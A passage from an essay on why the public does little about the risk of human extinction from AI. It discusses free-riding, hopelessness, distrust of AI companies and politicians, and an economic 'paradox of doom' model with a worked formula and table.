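Many people may also doubt that they can make a difference, or prefer to let others do the work. Suppose a million campaigners together could lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. Each campaigner's share of that reduction would be one in 100 million. For a person who thinks only of her own survival, that is about as valuable as avoiding a one-mile drive, and she would benefit from the others' work whether or not she joined. If she counts every life equally, her few weekends of campaigning would save 80 of the world's 8 billion people on average.

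A free-rider stays at home because she expects others to go, while a person with a low sense of influence stays at home because she thinks even a million campaigners would fail. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling some people that a campaign already has plenty of members and is close to winning. This should make free-riders less inclined to join and people who had thought the cause hopeless more inclined. The effect of the hopeful article in the Oxford experiment suggests that hopelessness is at least part of the problem.

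Distrust may add to the hopelessness. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses at least to some extent to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power.

Only 26% in the Politico poll thought the AI companies' warnings were marketing, and about half thought AI leaders genuinely believed them. People can distrust the companies and still believe the warnings, just as people who distrust a tobacco company would believe it if it announced that cigarettes kill. Distrust of the companies also gives people a reason to want regulation, so by itself it can't explain inaction.

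Distrust of politicians explains more. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few people thought either party would handle it better than the other. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the parties on the issue can't express that fear by choosing one. She may sensibly vote on healthcare instead, and a pollster would then record AI as unimportant to her.

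Psychological distance is a popular explanation for indifference to climate change, and writers have extended it to AI. It comes from construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are unlikely, far away in time or space, or happening to strangers. On this view, extinction decades from now is too abstract to move people. The theory is in doubt, since 19 of 20 studies of it failed to replicate in a 2025 audit. People may still care less about later dangers simply because they prefer benefits sooner. But Coxon and Hubinger spoke of years rather than generations, so the danger would not have seemed very distant to a reader who believed them.

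### The paradox of doom

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses an economic model to explain weak efforts to prevent extinction without assuming denial or numbness. In the model, people who recognize a high risk of extinction value the future less because they expect less of it to arrive, so they have less reason to invest in preventing extinction.

In the model, extinction affects people differently from their own death. A mother who will die in forty years can still care about the year 2100 if her children will be alive then, so having children can offset at least part of the impatience caused by her own mortality. Because extinction would kill the children too, it makes people impatient in a way that ordinary death need not.

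A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose each year that humanity survives is worth v, people discount each later year by a rate ρ because they are impatient, and extinction has a constant yearly probability h. The whole future is then worth about

V = v / (ρ + h)

The formula adds the yearly risk of extinction to ρ, the rate of impatience. If ρ is 1% and there is no extinction risk, the future is worth 100 good years. Adding a yearly risk of 1%, roughly equivalent to Hubinger's 10% in a decade, reduces that to 50.

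| Yearly risk of extinction | Value of the future, in years | Gain from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points | Gain from removing a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 1% | 50 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 16.7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The third column shows the paradox. Cutting the yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 9.1 years when the world is fairly safe and only 0.3 when it is very dangerous. This is because the cut protects a long future in the safer world, while in the dangerous one the remaining risk will probably kill everyone soon anyway. People who understood this would spend about thirty times as much on the same reduction in the safe world, and they would be right to do so by their own values.

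But the paradox depends on how much risk prevention can remove. If a safety programme removes a tenth of whatever risk exists, it is worth more at a yearly risk of 1% than at 0.1%, as the last column shows. Its value starts to fall only when the risk exceeds the rate of impatience. Prevention plausibly does reduce risk in proportion, since there are more accidents to prevent when a technology is dangerous.

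The assumption that the yearly risk stays constant matters even more. At 1% a year forever, humanity would last about a century on average, and nobody could do much for the distant future. But many people who worry about AI expect a single dangerous period, after which humanity either has the technology under control or is gone. Lowering a one-time risk by one percentage point saves one percent of the future in expectation, whether the risk starts at 10% or 50%. In that case there is no paradox, and learning that the danger is greater gives people no less reason to act.

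The evidence on public attitudes doesn't favour the model either. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see a risk and to want a pause (58% to 44% for the pause). The two groups differ in many other ways, but the frightening article in the randomized Oxford experiment also raised both perceived risk and support for a pause. However, supporting a pause requires no sacrifice from most people today, and the model is about people who must give something up. A fairer test would be to ask people who see a high risk and people who see a low one how much extra tax they would pay for the same reduction in risk.
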